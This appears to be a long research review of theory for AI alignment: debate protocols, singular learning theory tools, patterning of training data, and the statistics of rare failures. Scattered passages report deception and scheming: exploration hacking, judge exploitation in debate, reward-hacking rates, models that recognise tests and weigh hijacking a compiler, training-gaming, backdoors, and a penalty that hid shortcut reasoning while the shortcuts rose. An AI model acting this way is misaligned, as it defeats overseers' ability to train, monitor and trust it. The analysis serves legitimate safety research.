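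However, in early runs with no word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of exploitation unless the rules restrict the players. They stopped it with limits of up to 150 words, and also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. Their game was much simpler than prover-estimator debate, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem, but it suggests that fairly small rule changes can determine where training settles. For now, people find the right changes by trial and error.

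### Stuck in the wrong place, or holding back

A developer would also need to know whether a particular training run had reached the equilibrium. Rewards stop rising there, but also at a poor local optimum, where every small change lowers the reward even though a much better strategy exists. UK AISI asks whether learning theory could tell the two apart. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence that training avoids such optima, but that learning theory might provide some.

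Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging success by the prover's average payoff, because a prover that is often wrong can't get a high payoff against a good estimator. The check fails if the estimator is bad. In Lechner and colleagues' example, the defender with the wrong answer won every round, so its score looked perfect. The developer could freeze the prover and keep training the estimator to see whether the prover's payoff falls. If it does, the estimator wasn't good enough before. If it doesn't, the estimator may be close to the best reply, or its training may be stuck.

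The existing tools of singular learning theory help only partly, because the local learning coefficient describes only the weights near the current ones and can't reveal a better strategy far away.

A capable model might also avoid the equilibrium on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium, though they admit this is mostly a hunch. They want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but they don't know how to get them. One advantage of such guarantees is that they don't require a definition of scheming, only evidence about whether the model could have scored much higher.

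One proposal uses susceptibilities, an SLT measurement of how a trained network responds to small changes in its data. If adding a little of some kind of data would raise the reward by a surprising amount, the model may have been avoiding the behavior that data teaches. This would give SLT a specific role in the safety case. But susceptibilities only measure responses to small changes, and learning a strategy the model has never tried may require a large one.

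### After deployment

The theorem covers only questions from the same source as the training questions, but a deployed agent will also face others. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and this worked fairly well. When they later trained it on poetry, it still answered questions properly, but it would readily write racist poems.

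Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the agent. Developers would use debate to examine everything it does and would update it regularly with the same rewards as before. This limits the average error rate, but mistakes can still happen between updates, so the approach works only where a few mistakes can't do much damage. Continued training may also make the agent more capable and so give it more ways to do harm.

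UK AISI's agenda turns these weaknesses into questions for theorists:

- How can developers keep the error rate at ε after deployment?
- How quickly do models forget safety constraints during further training, and can anyone prove a limit on that rate?
- Can developers restrict what a system is able to do in the remaining ε of cases?
- Could a method like online training work on actions that a system is only considering, before it takes them?

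The second question most clearly needs a descriptive theory. It is a quantitative version of Murfet's question about which structures last when the data change, and it has no accepted answer yet, even for simple networks. The third question may need no theory of training, since a datacentre with no outside connection restricts an agent regardless of what it has learned.

### Asking less of training

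Theorists can also change the game so that the guarantee needs weaker assumptions about training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which the attacker may object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the defender loses if the objection is right. Otherwise the attacker picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. If the original claim is false, the attacker catches the defender with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is at least one debate in 1,024, so the debaters have to repeat the process many times. Checking every claim would take far longer. If each claim splits into 99 others, the bottom level contains about 9.5 billion claims.

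Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. This holds for each individual question, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds only on average. Li and colleagues say that training for this kind of equilibrium is much more stable and tractable in practice than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the best reply keeps changing with the opponent.

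But training still has to find the dominant strategy. Lechner and colleagues' defender never tried a choice that would have beaten every attacker. So the protocol's worst-case guarantee covers debaters that follow the prescribed strategy, and whether a trained network does so depends on training.

### What Resolution is aiming for

Irving, then chief scientist of UK AISI, and Murfet helped found Resolution in 2026 with researchers from the institute's Alignment Team and from Timaeus. It therefore brings together people who work on debate and people who work on SLT. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in situations people can control will carry over to situations they cannot control.

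Their reasons range from a better scientific understanding of deep learning to asymptotic guarantees for particular training methods. These guarantees would rest on assumptions about training instead of applying directly to neural networks, and they aren't aiming for a complete theory of deep learning. They know of no approach of either kind that is highly likely to succeed by itself.

Resolution's founders suggest that SLT might provide the "knobs" by showing when to intervene in training to influence a model most, but not the settings, because it doesn't specify how the model should behave. Scalable oversight could help with the settings by judging which behaviour to reward. In return, theories of learning and games could show which equilibria training will reach. The founders point out that a safe equilibrium is no help if real training can't reach it.

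This division of labour makes sense, but neither half is ready. SLT doesn't yet predict the effect of an intervention on a large model well enough for a proof to rely on it. Irving told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that oversight would work on a superintelligent model. He added that obfuscated arguments have no good solution. He co-wrote the prover-estimator theorem, so he presumably thinks its assumptions are too strong for it to count as a solution.

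Irving's case for theory is that experiments can't yet test the situation that matters. Current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, while a superintelligent debater might continue for hundreds. Researchers can already model the longer debate mathematically and work out which methods would fail in it, so theory is useful even if it never leads to a guarantee.

Not everyone at Resolution shares the founders' priorities. Its agent foundations team includes Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team isn't endorsing all of Resolution's other work by joining. Gillen also thinks most AI safety research, including the team's own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon.

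### When the assumptions only nearly hold

Resolution hopes to gain confidence from its theorems "even if the hypotheses of the theorems don't strictly hold". Engineers routinely rely on theory this way. For example, the rule for choosing learning rates comes from an analysis of infinitely wide networks, and it works at ordinary widths. But engineers can test that rule by training a model and looking at the loss. It is much harder to test whether an AI system's answers are honest when nobody can judge them, which is why people wanted a guarantee.

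A theorem is more useful here if it gives the rate at which its conclusion weakens as its assumptions fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem does, since the limit on errors grows in proportion to ε. But ε is measured against the tiny payoff R. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the guarantee becomes empty at ε = 20%. That value allows the prover to lack a stable argument on only about one question in 20,000, and each player to fall short of its best payoff by only about 0.00005. It seems unlikely that anyone could show that a real system meets conditions this strict. A looser proof technique, a shallower debate or more stable arguments might help.

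The theorem does not similarly allow for mistakes by the human judge. In ordinary online learning, a learner gets feedback on one case at a time, and its error rate can fall to about the rate of false feedback. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning through debate can be much more sensitive to false feedback. For some problems that debaters can learn with at most m mistakes when the judge is perfect, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to mk. So if m is 50, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time might ruin the training. They also prove that cooperating debaters can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16mk, which limits the damage.

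Exactly how an assumption fails also matters. An early version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the separate probability of each claim instead. Both definitions express the idea that small errors shouldn't matter much, so a developer who had checked only that arguments were "roughly stable" wouldn't have known whether the theorem applied.

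Buhl and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that a proof of a low error rate should make people fairly confident that a system isn't badly misaligned, partly because human judges may make fewer mistakes when the stakes are high. This is plausible if errors arise by accident, but much less so if the system looks for the cases where judges are weakest, and the theorem can't be used to tell which is happening.

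Resolution's founders accept some of this. They describe their future theories and proofs as toys, and say that further experiments could always increase the confidence a proof provides. On that view, a theorem whose assumptions nearly hold can guide the design of training, but most of the assurance has to come from measuring how nearly they hold, which would itself require a good theory of training.

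### Guarantees for idealised agents

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is to define idealised agents precisely, prove what they will learn and do, and leave the connection to deep learning for later. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), Kosoy says the theory will eventually let researchers prove that alignment methods work under well-defined assumptions.

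The agents are idealised, but they have to be computable. Solomonoff induction considers every possible program, so no computer can carry it out. UK AISI, whose agenda draws on Kosoy's work, asks for a way of describing hypotheses that still favours simple ones but lets an agent plan well in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the description. The institute wants its safety guarantees to apply eventually to agents that can run on the hardware of the leading AI companies.

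Irreversible mistakes are an obstacle to any guarantee about learning. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons. One is harmless and the other destroys the agent, so it can't learn which is which by trying them. Without other information, no learning method can guarantee a better than even chance of survival whichever button is harmless. A guarantee therefore has to assume that the agent starts with some knowledge or gets advice. UK AISI asks for an algorithm that performs well in the long run even in environments with such traps.

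The same algorithm would also have to cope with a world that matches none of its hypotheses, which is the normal situation for an agent much smaller than the world. Kosoy addresses this with infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world. An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified, and it chooses the action that does best in the worst case each hypothesis allows. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview, describes a possible alignment method based on this mathematics, Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to learn a user's values reliably and act on them.

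If this programme succeeds, its guarantees will cover the learning process. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to assume that training reached an equilibrium, whereas Kosoy's theorems would include a proof that the agent learns, because the learning algorithm would be part of the agent's definition. The disadvantage is that companies build neural networks, so to use the guarantees they would have to build Kosoy's agents instead and make them competitive, or someone would have to show that trained networks behave enough like those agents. Showing that would require the links from ideal inference to gradient descent and to neural networks that Kosoy found missing from SLT, so this route may also need a theory of training.

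The two routes already overlap. Vinayak Pathak, who co-wrote the paper on learning through debate, works at CORAL. Some of that paper's strongest results are exact limits on how many mistakes an ideal learner will make, in the style of Kosoy's programme. The learner that achieves the best limit tracks every possible judge that fits the verdicts so far and plans against the worst of them. Nobody has shown that a neural network trained by gradient descent does anything similar.

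## Theory of training in place of a guarantee: watching and steering what a model learns

The owner of a bracket checker may be able to get a network that learns the nesting rule even if they can't prove that training will produce it. They would need a way to see which rule is forming during training and a way to work out which training strings favour nesting. If the network started counting brackets instead, they could change the data and continue training. Much of the experimental work on singular learning theory in alignment is an attempt to build these tools for larger models.

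### From data to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe training as a chain of causes. Patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the weights. The landscape guides the path the weights take during training. That path determines which algorithms the network ends up with, and those algorithms determine how it behaves on new inputs. Timaeus, in a February 2025 review of its own work, adds that the architecture helps shape the landscape and the learning rule helps determine the path.

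In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues left strings like ")(" out of the training data, so the loss landscape had at least two equally low regions, one for counting brackets and one for checking their nesting. The random seed affected which region the weights reached.

Developers choose a model's training data and test its behaviour, but they see little of what happens in between. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want progress on two skills, which they call reading and writing. Reading is interpretability, or working out which algorithms a network has learned. Writing is choosing data so that the network learns the algorithms people want.

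Steering what a model learns may take more than collecting examples of good behaviour, because real data also contain deep patterns that nobody wants a model to act on. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give an example that Murfet calls the "Queen's dilemma". A very capable model that has learned that human decisions are poor compared with its own might sideline people without openly contradicting them. Developers could hardly filter this pattern out, because much of what people write contains evidence of human error.

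Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to steer what a model learns, because the model's own actions produce some of its training data. Most existing tools treat the data as fixed, so they cover only part of how developers train advanced models.

### The plan of 2023

*Towards Developmental Interpretability*, published in July 2023, set out the first version of the programme. It proposed following a network through training and explaining its structure one change at a time, whereas most interpretability researchers analyse a finished network. The changes of interest were phase transitions, which are sudden moves from one kind of solution to another, like those the free energy formula predicts.

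Researchers would learn to detect a transition as it happened, find the weights involved, and relate the new structure to what was already there. People testing the model would then know when and where to look. In the best case, developers could abort or intervene in a training run when a network began to learn something like deception. A commenter on the plan gave another reason to focus on transitions, which is that behaviour changes slowly enough between them for an observer to see where it is heading, whereas extrapolation fails at the transitions themselves.

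The authors allowed six months for checks on known examples before building new tools. They also listed four ways in which the programme could fail:

- Most important structures might form gradually, with no transition to detect.
- Transitions might happen almost constantly, with no good way to pick out the ones that matter.
- A typical transition might involve most of the network, so researchers would have to reinterpret the whole thing each time.
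- Researchers might understand each structure separately but be unable to combine them into an account of the finished model.

They had some evidence against the third problem, because networks can perform well even when training can adjust them in only a few directions. The first problem has since appeared for at least one skill. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, learned to match brackets only partially and gradually.

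### Stages that the loss doesn't show

The programme's first tool was the local learning coefficient (LLC), estimated repeatedly during training. Timaeus reports that small language models go through distinct stages, five in its main example, and that the LLC can show where one stage ends even when the loss curve doesn't. The stages match structures in the data. In one stage, the models learn to use repetition, so if "the cat" has appeared earlier in a text and "the" appears again, they predict "cat". The parts of a transformer that do this are called the induction circuit.

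In mid-2023, Murfet used the free energy formula to predict one type of hidden stage. In this type, the loss should stay roughly level while the LLC falls, as the network moves to a simpler solution that is about as accurate. He and his colleagues later found one such stage in language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression. He said that standard measures of the loss's curvature didn't seem to reflect the change in one of the regression stages.

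To intervene, developers also need the warning to come early. One of the researchers behind the plan said in 2023 that, in the few cases studied so far, the learning coefficient seemed to show a transition sooner than performance did. The researcher didn't know whether it would be soon enough.

A single LLC for the whole network doesn't show which part is changing, so Timaeus worked with others on refined LLCs, which vary only one component's weights or measure the loss on only one type of data. They tested these on a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. The heads' LLC curves separated as the heads took on different roles, such as induction and bracket matching, and some induction heads specialised partly in computer code.

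The LLC of a head typically rose and then fell. Murfet suggested that a component should be harder to change by further training once its LLC has fallen. If so, measuring the LLC could help answer his older question about which structures last when the data change.

### Susceptibilities

An LLC measures how tightly the data constrain a component, but it doesn't identify the data responsible. Garrett Baker and colleagues addressed this in *Structural Inference* (2025) with susceptibilities, which estimate, without retraining the network, how a small change in the data would affect a property of it.

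As with the LLC, researchers let the weights wander near their trained values. At each stop they record the property of interest, φ, and the loss ℓ on one training example. The example's susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where L is the average training loss and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose the weights take each of four settings equally often, and φ is the loss on a set of hard test questions. At two of the settings, φ is 1 and the loss on the training example is 1 below average. At the other two, φ is 3 and the loss on the example is 1 above average. The covariance is 1, so χ is −1, and giving the example more weight should lower the test loss.

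It should do so because a Bayesian learner that gives an example more weight shifts probability towards the settings that fit it, which here also have the low test loss. If, before rescaling, the extra weight multiplies the probability of the first two settings by e^0.1 and that of the other two by e^(−0.1), the average test loss falls from 2 to about 1.90, close to the fall of 0.1 that the covariance predicts.

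In the 3-million-parameter transformer, one of the strongest patterns in the susceptibilities linked repeated phrases to the induction circuit. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes a broader search in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. The researchers grouped words by their susceptibilities and found 510 interpretable clusters, 50.8% of which matched directions that sparse autoencoders had found. The clusters also stayed coherent when the researchers measured them with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The overlap is a good sign because the two methods work very differently, but knowing which patterns a model responds to is not yet enough to predict what it will do.

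### Choosing data to change what a model learns

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Murfet run the calculation backwards. They start with the change they want and work out which change to the data should produce it. Put the susceptibilities in a table χ, with a row for each property and a column for each training example. For small changes,

change in properties = χ × change in weights on the data

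Many changes to the data could produce the same result, and the method picks the smallest. Suppose a property has susceptibility −3 to the first example and −1 to the second, and the goal is to lower the property by 1. The smallest change adds 0.3 to the first example's weight and 0.1 to the second's, which changes the property by −3 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = −1.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit. They trained 16 copies of the small transformer, counting the tokens most closely linked to the circuit at zero, one, two or four times their normal weight. At zero, induction heads hardly formed. At four times, they formed sooner, and the models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. Common sense and the theory both lead one to expect this, because a network that never has to predict repeated phrases gains little by learning to copy them. The theory contributed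 a way to find the relevant tokens from measurements of the network.

They then returned to the bracket checkers of Li and colleagues, a harder test. They looked for familiar strings that would change the LLC of one rule more than the other. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. These should make nesting more complex and so favour counting. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets lead the running count for more of the string than opening ones do. These should favour nesting. Both rules give the same answer on every string of either type, so neither gains an advantage in loss. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on the withheld strings, where only nesting gives the right answer.

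| Training data | Average accuracy on withheld strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

Both datasets moved the networks in the intended direction, and all 100 networks trained with extra "almost nested" strings learned to count. This is good evidence that small changes in training data can determine how a network handles unfamiliar inputs.

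The explanation did less well than the prediction. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the LLC of counting, but they lowered the LLC of both rules, nesting's more than counting's. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones. A developer who relied on this method could get the right result for the wrong reason, and so have little basis for expecting it to work next time.

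The method also relied partly on the withheld strings. To find useful training strings, Wang and Murfet measured 30 networks they had already sorted by their answers to strings like ")(". Anyone who can sort networks this way could add those strings to the training data, which would be a much stronger intervention. Patterning would be more valuable where developers can recognise a bad solution in a few models but can't train against it directly.

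### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

The largest test so far concerns reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. They tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, even wrong ones. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce this bias in a reward model built from Google's Gemma 2 9B, without collecting new data.

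Wang and colleagues measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model chooses between a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the more elaborate style on Easy questions, the wrong answer does on Hard questions, and the styles match on Normal questions. Guessing would score 50% on each set. They estimated how every training example affected the loss on the three sets, and set a target of worse performance on Easy and better performance on Hard. They then reweighted the training examples and retrained the model. A second version used 15 targets, one for each combination of difficulty and subject.

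| Accuracy (%) | Original | 3 targets | 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model clearly relied less on style. Some loss on Easy is expected, because the model gets less help from style. But the model didn't get better at recognising right answers. Its accuracy fell slightly on Normal, where style is no help, and on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Since Wang and colleagues took both their target and their main score from RM-Bench, the gain on Hard mostly shows that they could change the behaviour they targeted.

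The method also helped explain why the three-target model did much worse on questions that touch on safety but that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the decline to a small class of training examples, confirmed this with a further experiment, and used the finding to design the 15 targets. The weights they calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Developers could therefore do the compute-intensive calculation on a small model and use the result on a larger one.

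For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining. Its best published gain on Hard is 13.2 points, on a different reward model, so patterning seems about as good as SteerRM.

Wang and colleagues describe style bias as a litmus test, since developers who can't control something so simple have little hope of controlling anything more important. Success with style bias is weaker evidence that they could control more important behavior, because the method needs a measurable target, such as a benchmark. A benchmark can measure style bias, but none reliably measures what a model would do with a real chance to seize power.

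### An outside test of the instruments

Ji, Wang and Sun, at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether the geometry of the loss shows which parts of a network matter. They first switched off components of Pythia-1B to find out which ones it uses to match brackets, and identified a circuit of 26 components out of 144. They then measured the loss landscape around every component at 154 points in training.

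At the end of training, components with higher LLC estimates tended to be the ones whose removal did more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

Their results for changes over time are less encouraging for the 2023 plan. When a component became more important, the curvature of the loss around it tended to rise too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the importance of a typical component instead. Curvature could therefore indicate that the model was changing, but it was much worse at indicating where. A count of the directions in which the data constrain a component was more specific, but it barely tracked the growth of the components in the circuit.

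Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating the LLC. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate partly describes networks that behave differently from the trained one. When the tether holding the sampler near the trained weights was tight enough to prevent this, the estimate mostly reflected the tether. Timaeus had said in early 2025 that its main concerns about working with large models were resolved, partly because a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements, but consistent measurements can still describe the wrong region.

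When Ji and colleagues kept only the samples where predictions stayed the same, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At one representative setting, everything beyond ordinary curvature changed the estimate by about 0.03%. Singular learning theory adds to older statistics mainly by handling landscapes that aren't quadratic, so the older tools would have done nearly as well here. They also found no clear dividing line between constrained and free directions, which fits Vaintrob's objection that real networks may lack the exact singularities the theory assumes.

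One result favours the sampler that moves too far to stay local. Its estimates tracked the network's growing ability to represent the distance back to the last unmatched bracket (correlation 0.46), while none of the strictly local measurements tracked it. Such estimates may be useful, though nobody yet understands why. The study covers one model and mostly one artificial task, so other circuits may behave differently.

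### The applications promised in 2025

In its February 2025 review, Timaeus named two safety projects with UK AISI that it meant to finish by April. One aimed to tell whether a model had done well on an evaluation by memorising or by generalising, and the other to find theoretical limits on compressing a model's weights. Timaeus also wanted to predict how easily people could undo a model's safety training, and hoped to show concrete safety improvements in frontier models within six to 12 months.

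The compression project led to the paper by Urdshals and colleagues, which appeared that October. Compression matters for security because a thief has to transfer the weights out of the company's network. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. A company that knew how far its model could be compressed would know how much outgoing data to treat as suspicious.

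Urdshals and colleagues prove that one can send data by first describing a suitable model and then encoding the data with it, which adds about λ log n to the message length. This shows that this much compression is possible, but the company would need proof that no thief could compress the model further. The experiments don't show this either, because they test particular methods and someone may invent a better one. Urdshals and colleagues describe their work as "a path toward" evaluating the limits of compression, which seems right.

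A low coefficient λ isn't enough by itself to tell generalisation from memorisation. In the regression models of Carroll and colleagues, whether memorising had the lower λ depended on the number of tasks. An evaluator would also need to know how complex each kind of solution is for the task in question.

Murfet's suggestion about falling LLCs could be the basis of a direct test of how robust safety training is. Researchers could measure the components that make a model refuse dangerous requests, predict which models will keep refusing after further training, and then train those models further to check the predictions.

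The reward model study is the closest of these to what AI companies do. Wang and colleagues call it the first use of patterning beyond small models and synthetic tasks. It appeared 19 months after Timaeus's review, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is much smaller than frontier models.

### Correct predictions and useful ones

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned the usefulness of this whole line of work in an online exchange with Murfet in July 2024. Greenblatt couldn't think of an application of singular learning theory that was both plausible and considerably useful. Researchers had shown that the LLC could be used to detect when a small transformer gained various abilities, but anyone could find that out by testing the transformer at different points in training. The experiments also weren't much like the cases where direct testing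 is impossible. Greenblatt accepted that the theory made correct predictions, but didn't think this made it useful.

Greenblatt also doubted that transitions would be useful to monitor in a large model. Many of them probably happen at once throughout training, and a gradual improvement may be the average of many small jumps. This is the second failure on the 2023 list, and Murfet agreed that it was a serious concern. He saw the refined LLCs as his group's response, since they measure one part of the network at a time.

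Murfet replied mainly that his group had deliberately chosen cases where it could check the answers. The LLC is a natural candidate for telling apart solutions with the same loss and safety scores, but researchers first have to show that they can measure it and that it reflects something real. He argued that experiments that confirm a fundamental theory support far more conclusions than isolated experiments.

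He also pointed to the stages in which the LLC falls while the loss stays level. Researchers could measure thousands of things about a network, and without the theory they would have had no reason to connect any particular one with a change in how the network computes. This is a good answer to the claim that direct testing would have found the same facts, because people can only test for changes they think to look for. It is a weaker defense of the theory's usefulness, since nobody has shown that these stages matter for safety. Murfet conceded this, saying that "the pudding has yet to arrive".

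Another participant argued that direct testing may come too late for very capable models, which could be dangerous during testing or even training. This person thought few other approaches could support strong claims about a model before it finishes training. That is a good reason to want such instruments, but it doesn't show that the present ones are reliable enough.

Murfet asked what would change Greenblatt's mind. Greenblatt said that interesting predictions in some case would change his view a lot, and so would a notable improvement in predicting how models behave later, even for a limited set of cases.

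The bracket experiment arguably meets the first of these. Wang and Murfet used measurements on familiar strings to choose new training data and correctly predicted which way the answers to unfamiliar strings would shift. The reward model study adds a case from real alignment training, which Murfet had asked about.

Researchers have not passed the second test, better prediction of later behaviour. The bracket predictions gave a direction but no size, one of them rested on a mistaken explanation, and the measurements relied on networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings was already known. Wang and colleagues steered a reward model's scores, but any developer can get those scores by running the benchmark. To pass, researchers would have to use measurements of a trained model to predict its behaviour in a new situation more accurately than people using ordinary tests that take similar resources.

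Murfet's argument about theory also depends on the theory being the reason the instruments succeed. If ordinary curvature or statistical physics explains much of what they detect, as Vaintrob and the results of Ji and colleagues suggest, the instruments' successes in small models give less support to Murfet's wider conclusions.

### Training data that look harmless

The bracket experiment suggests that a developer can't skip all this just by reading the training data and removing anything bad.

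Someone reading the extra "almost nested" strings would have found nothing wrong with them, since both rules gave the right answer on every one. Yet every network trained on them ended up with the wrong rule.

Susceptibilities might help here, because they estimate how an example affects the model, even if the example looks harmless. But the developer would still have to choose which properties to measure, and would miss anything the model learned from the data that those properties didn't reflect.

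Some kinds of training data might also be harmful only in combination. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. If a backdoor required two kinds of data that were each harmless alone, inspecting either kind separately would not reveal the problem.

This would also be awkward for patterning, because the method adds up the effects of separate examples. Suppose the backdoor's strength is p × c, where p and c are the amounts of the two kinds of data. While c is zero, adding data of the first kind has no effect, so every example of that kind has zero susceptibility. If p is above zero at that point, only adding the second kind has any effect, and the developer may blame it alone.

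Repeated measurement during training would at least show that something had changed. Wang and Murfet hope eventually to adjust the data throughout training, which would require such measurement. But it would reveal the backdoor only if the developer was already measuring it, and whoever planted it would have chosen a trigger that nobody was likely to test.

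## Rare failures and models that behave well only to pass training

Tests show how a model typically behaves, and a descriptive theory would mostly do the same because it focuses on the average case. Such a theory could be right about 99.9% of a model's behaviour and still be wrong about every failure that matters. A backdoor with a well-chosen trigger is an extreme example of a failure that both could miss.

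### What a million clean tests show

Suppose an AI system passes a million independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in a million. We can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. But over a billion uses, a rate of 3 in a million still allows about 3,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion uses would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

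Three thousand failures in a billion uses would be excellent for a spelling checker, but a single failure might be too many for an agent that could switch off a company's security monitoring.

Current agents fail much more often than this when a task tempts them to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan measured reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Two Claude models had a rate of 4.1%, and several other developers' models had rates of 10% or more. Even at 0.8%, a thousand agents that each faced ten such tasks a day would together cheat about 80 times a day.

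Ordinary training is also slow to remove rare failures, as the free energy formula shows. Suppose a flaw adds 10 to the loss on one sample in a million, and the solution without the flaw has a learning coefficient 5 higher. The average losses differ by only 0.00001, so a Bayesian learner would start to prefer the better solution after about 8 million samples, which would include about eight instances of the rare case. If the case never came up in training, the learner would keep the flaw.

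The bound of 3 in a million also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that no attacker picks the inputs. It gives no guarantee if the model behaves differently outside tests. A model that cheated in 1% of real uses, but never when it recognised a test, could pass a million recognisable tests and then cheat ten million times in a billion real uses.

Models do recognise when they are being tested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model of that name is much more aware of evaluations than its predecessors. He quotes its reasoning about whether to hijack a compiler: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." The model decided against it, but its reason wouldn't apply if it thought nobody was watching.

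### Bets that could fail together

Training-gaming is doing whatever training rewards, for reasons other than sharing the trainers' aims. A model might do this because it aims at high scores for their own sake. Or it might have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well so that people will deploy it, which alignment researchers call scheming.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) argues that efforts to understand and shape generalisation could all fail because of training-gaming. He wrote the essay on returning to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with its own theoretical programme, so it is partly a case for that programme.

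When developers catch a model misbehaving, they can build training environments that penalise the behaviour and train until it stops. The model might then no longer try to cheat, or it might take more care not to get caught, and it would score well either way. Christiano thinks the last few years of evidence have made the second outcome look more likely. A schemer could be even harder to correct. If training happened to push a model towards an ambitious long-term goal, the model would have a reason to look good in every evaluation, so further training would reinforce that goal.

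Christiano considers research on generalisation promising but calls its approaches highly correlated bets. If five approaches each had an independent 25% chance of failing, all five would fail only about once in a thousand times. If a single condition would make them all fail, and that condition had a 25% chance of holding, all five would fail together 25% of the time. The condition that worries Christiano is that training-gaming emerges in very capable models regardless of the details of training.

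He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. The estimate covers monitoring and control as well as attempts to shape generalisation. He gives no separate figure for training-gaming, but if a breakdown requires every existing method to fail, the methods for shaping generalisation must be at least that likely to fail.

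The figure is separate from his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, although he says the two happen to be similar. He thinks there is a very good chance that existing methods could work but developers apply them too poorly, and a good chance that the methods break down but people find another approach in time.

One commenter replied that existing methods don't align even current systems. The commenter also claimed that recent hacking incidents had occurred at similar rates in all companies' models, even though the companies invested very different amounts in alignment. If true, this would support Christiano's worry that the details of training make little difference. Gray Swan's results suggest otherwise, since rates of cheating differed more than tenfold between models. But a model can also get a low rate by recognising the benchmark, so the results aren't conclusive.

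Christiano still supports descriptive work. He thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. He wants work on new methods to start early because, if existing methods broke down, he would expect slowing AI development to gain months or years rather than decades, and people to spend much of that time on immediate threats.

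### A penalty that mostly changed the wording

In one measured case, training changed what a model revealed more than what it did. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

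| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
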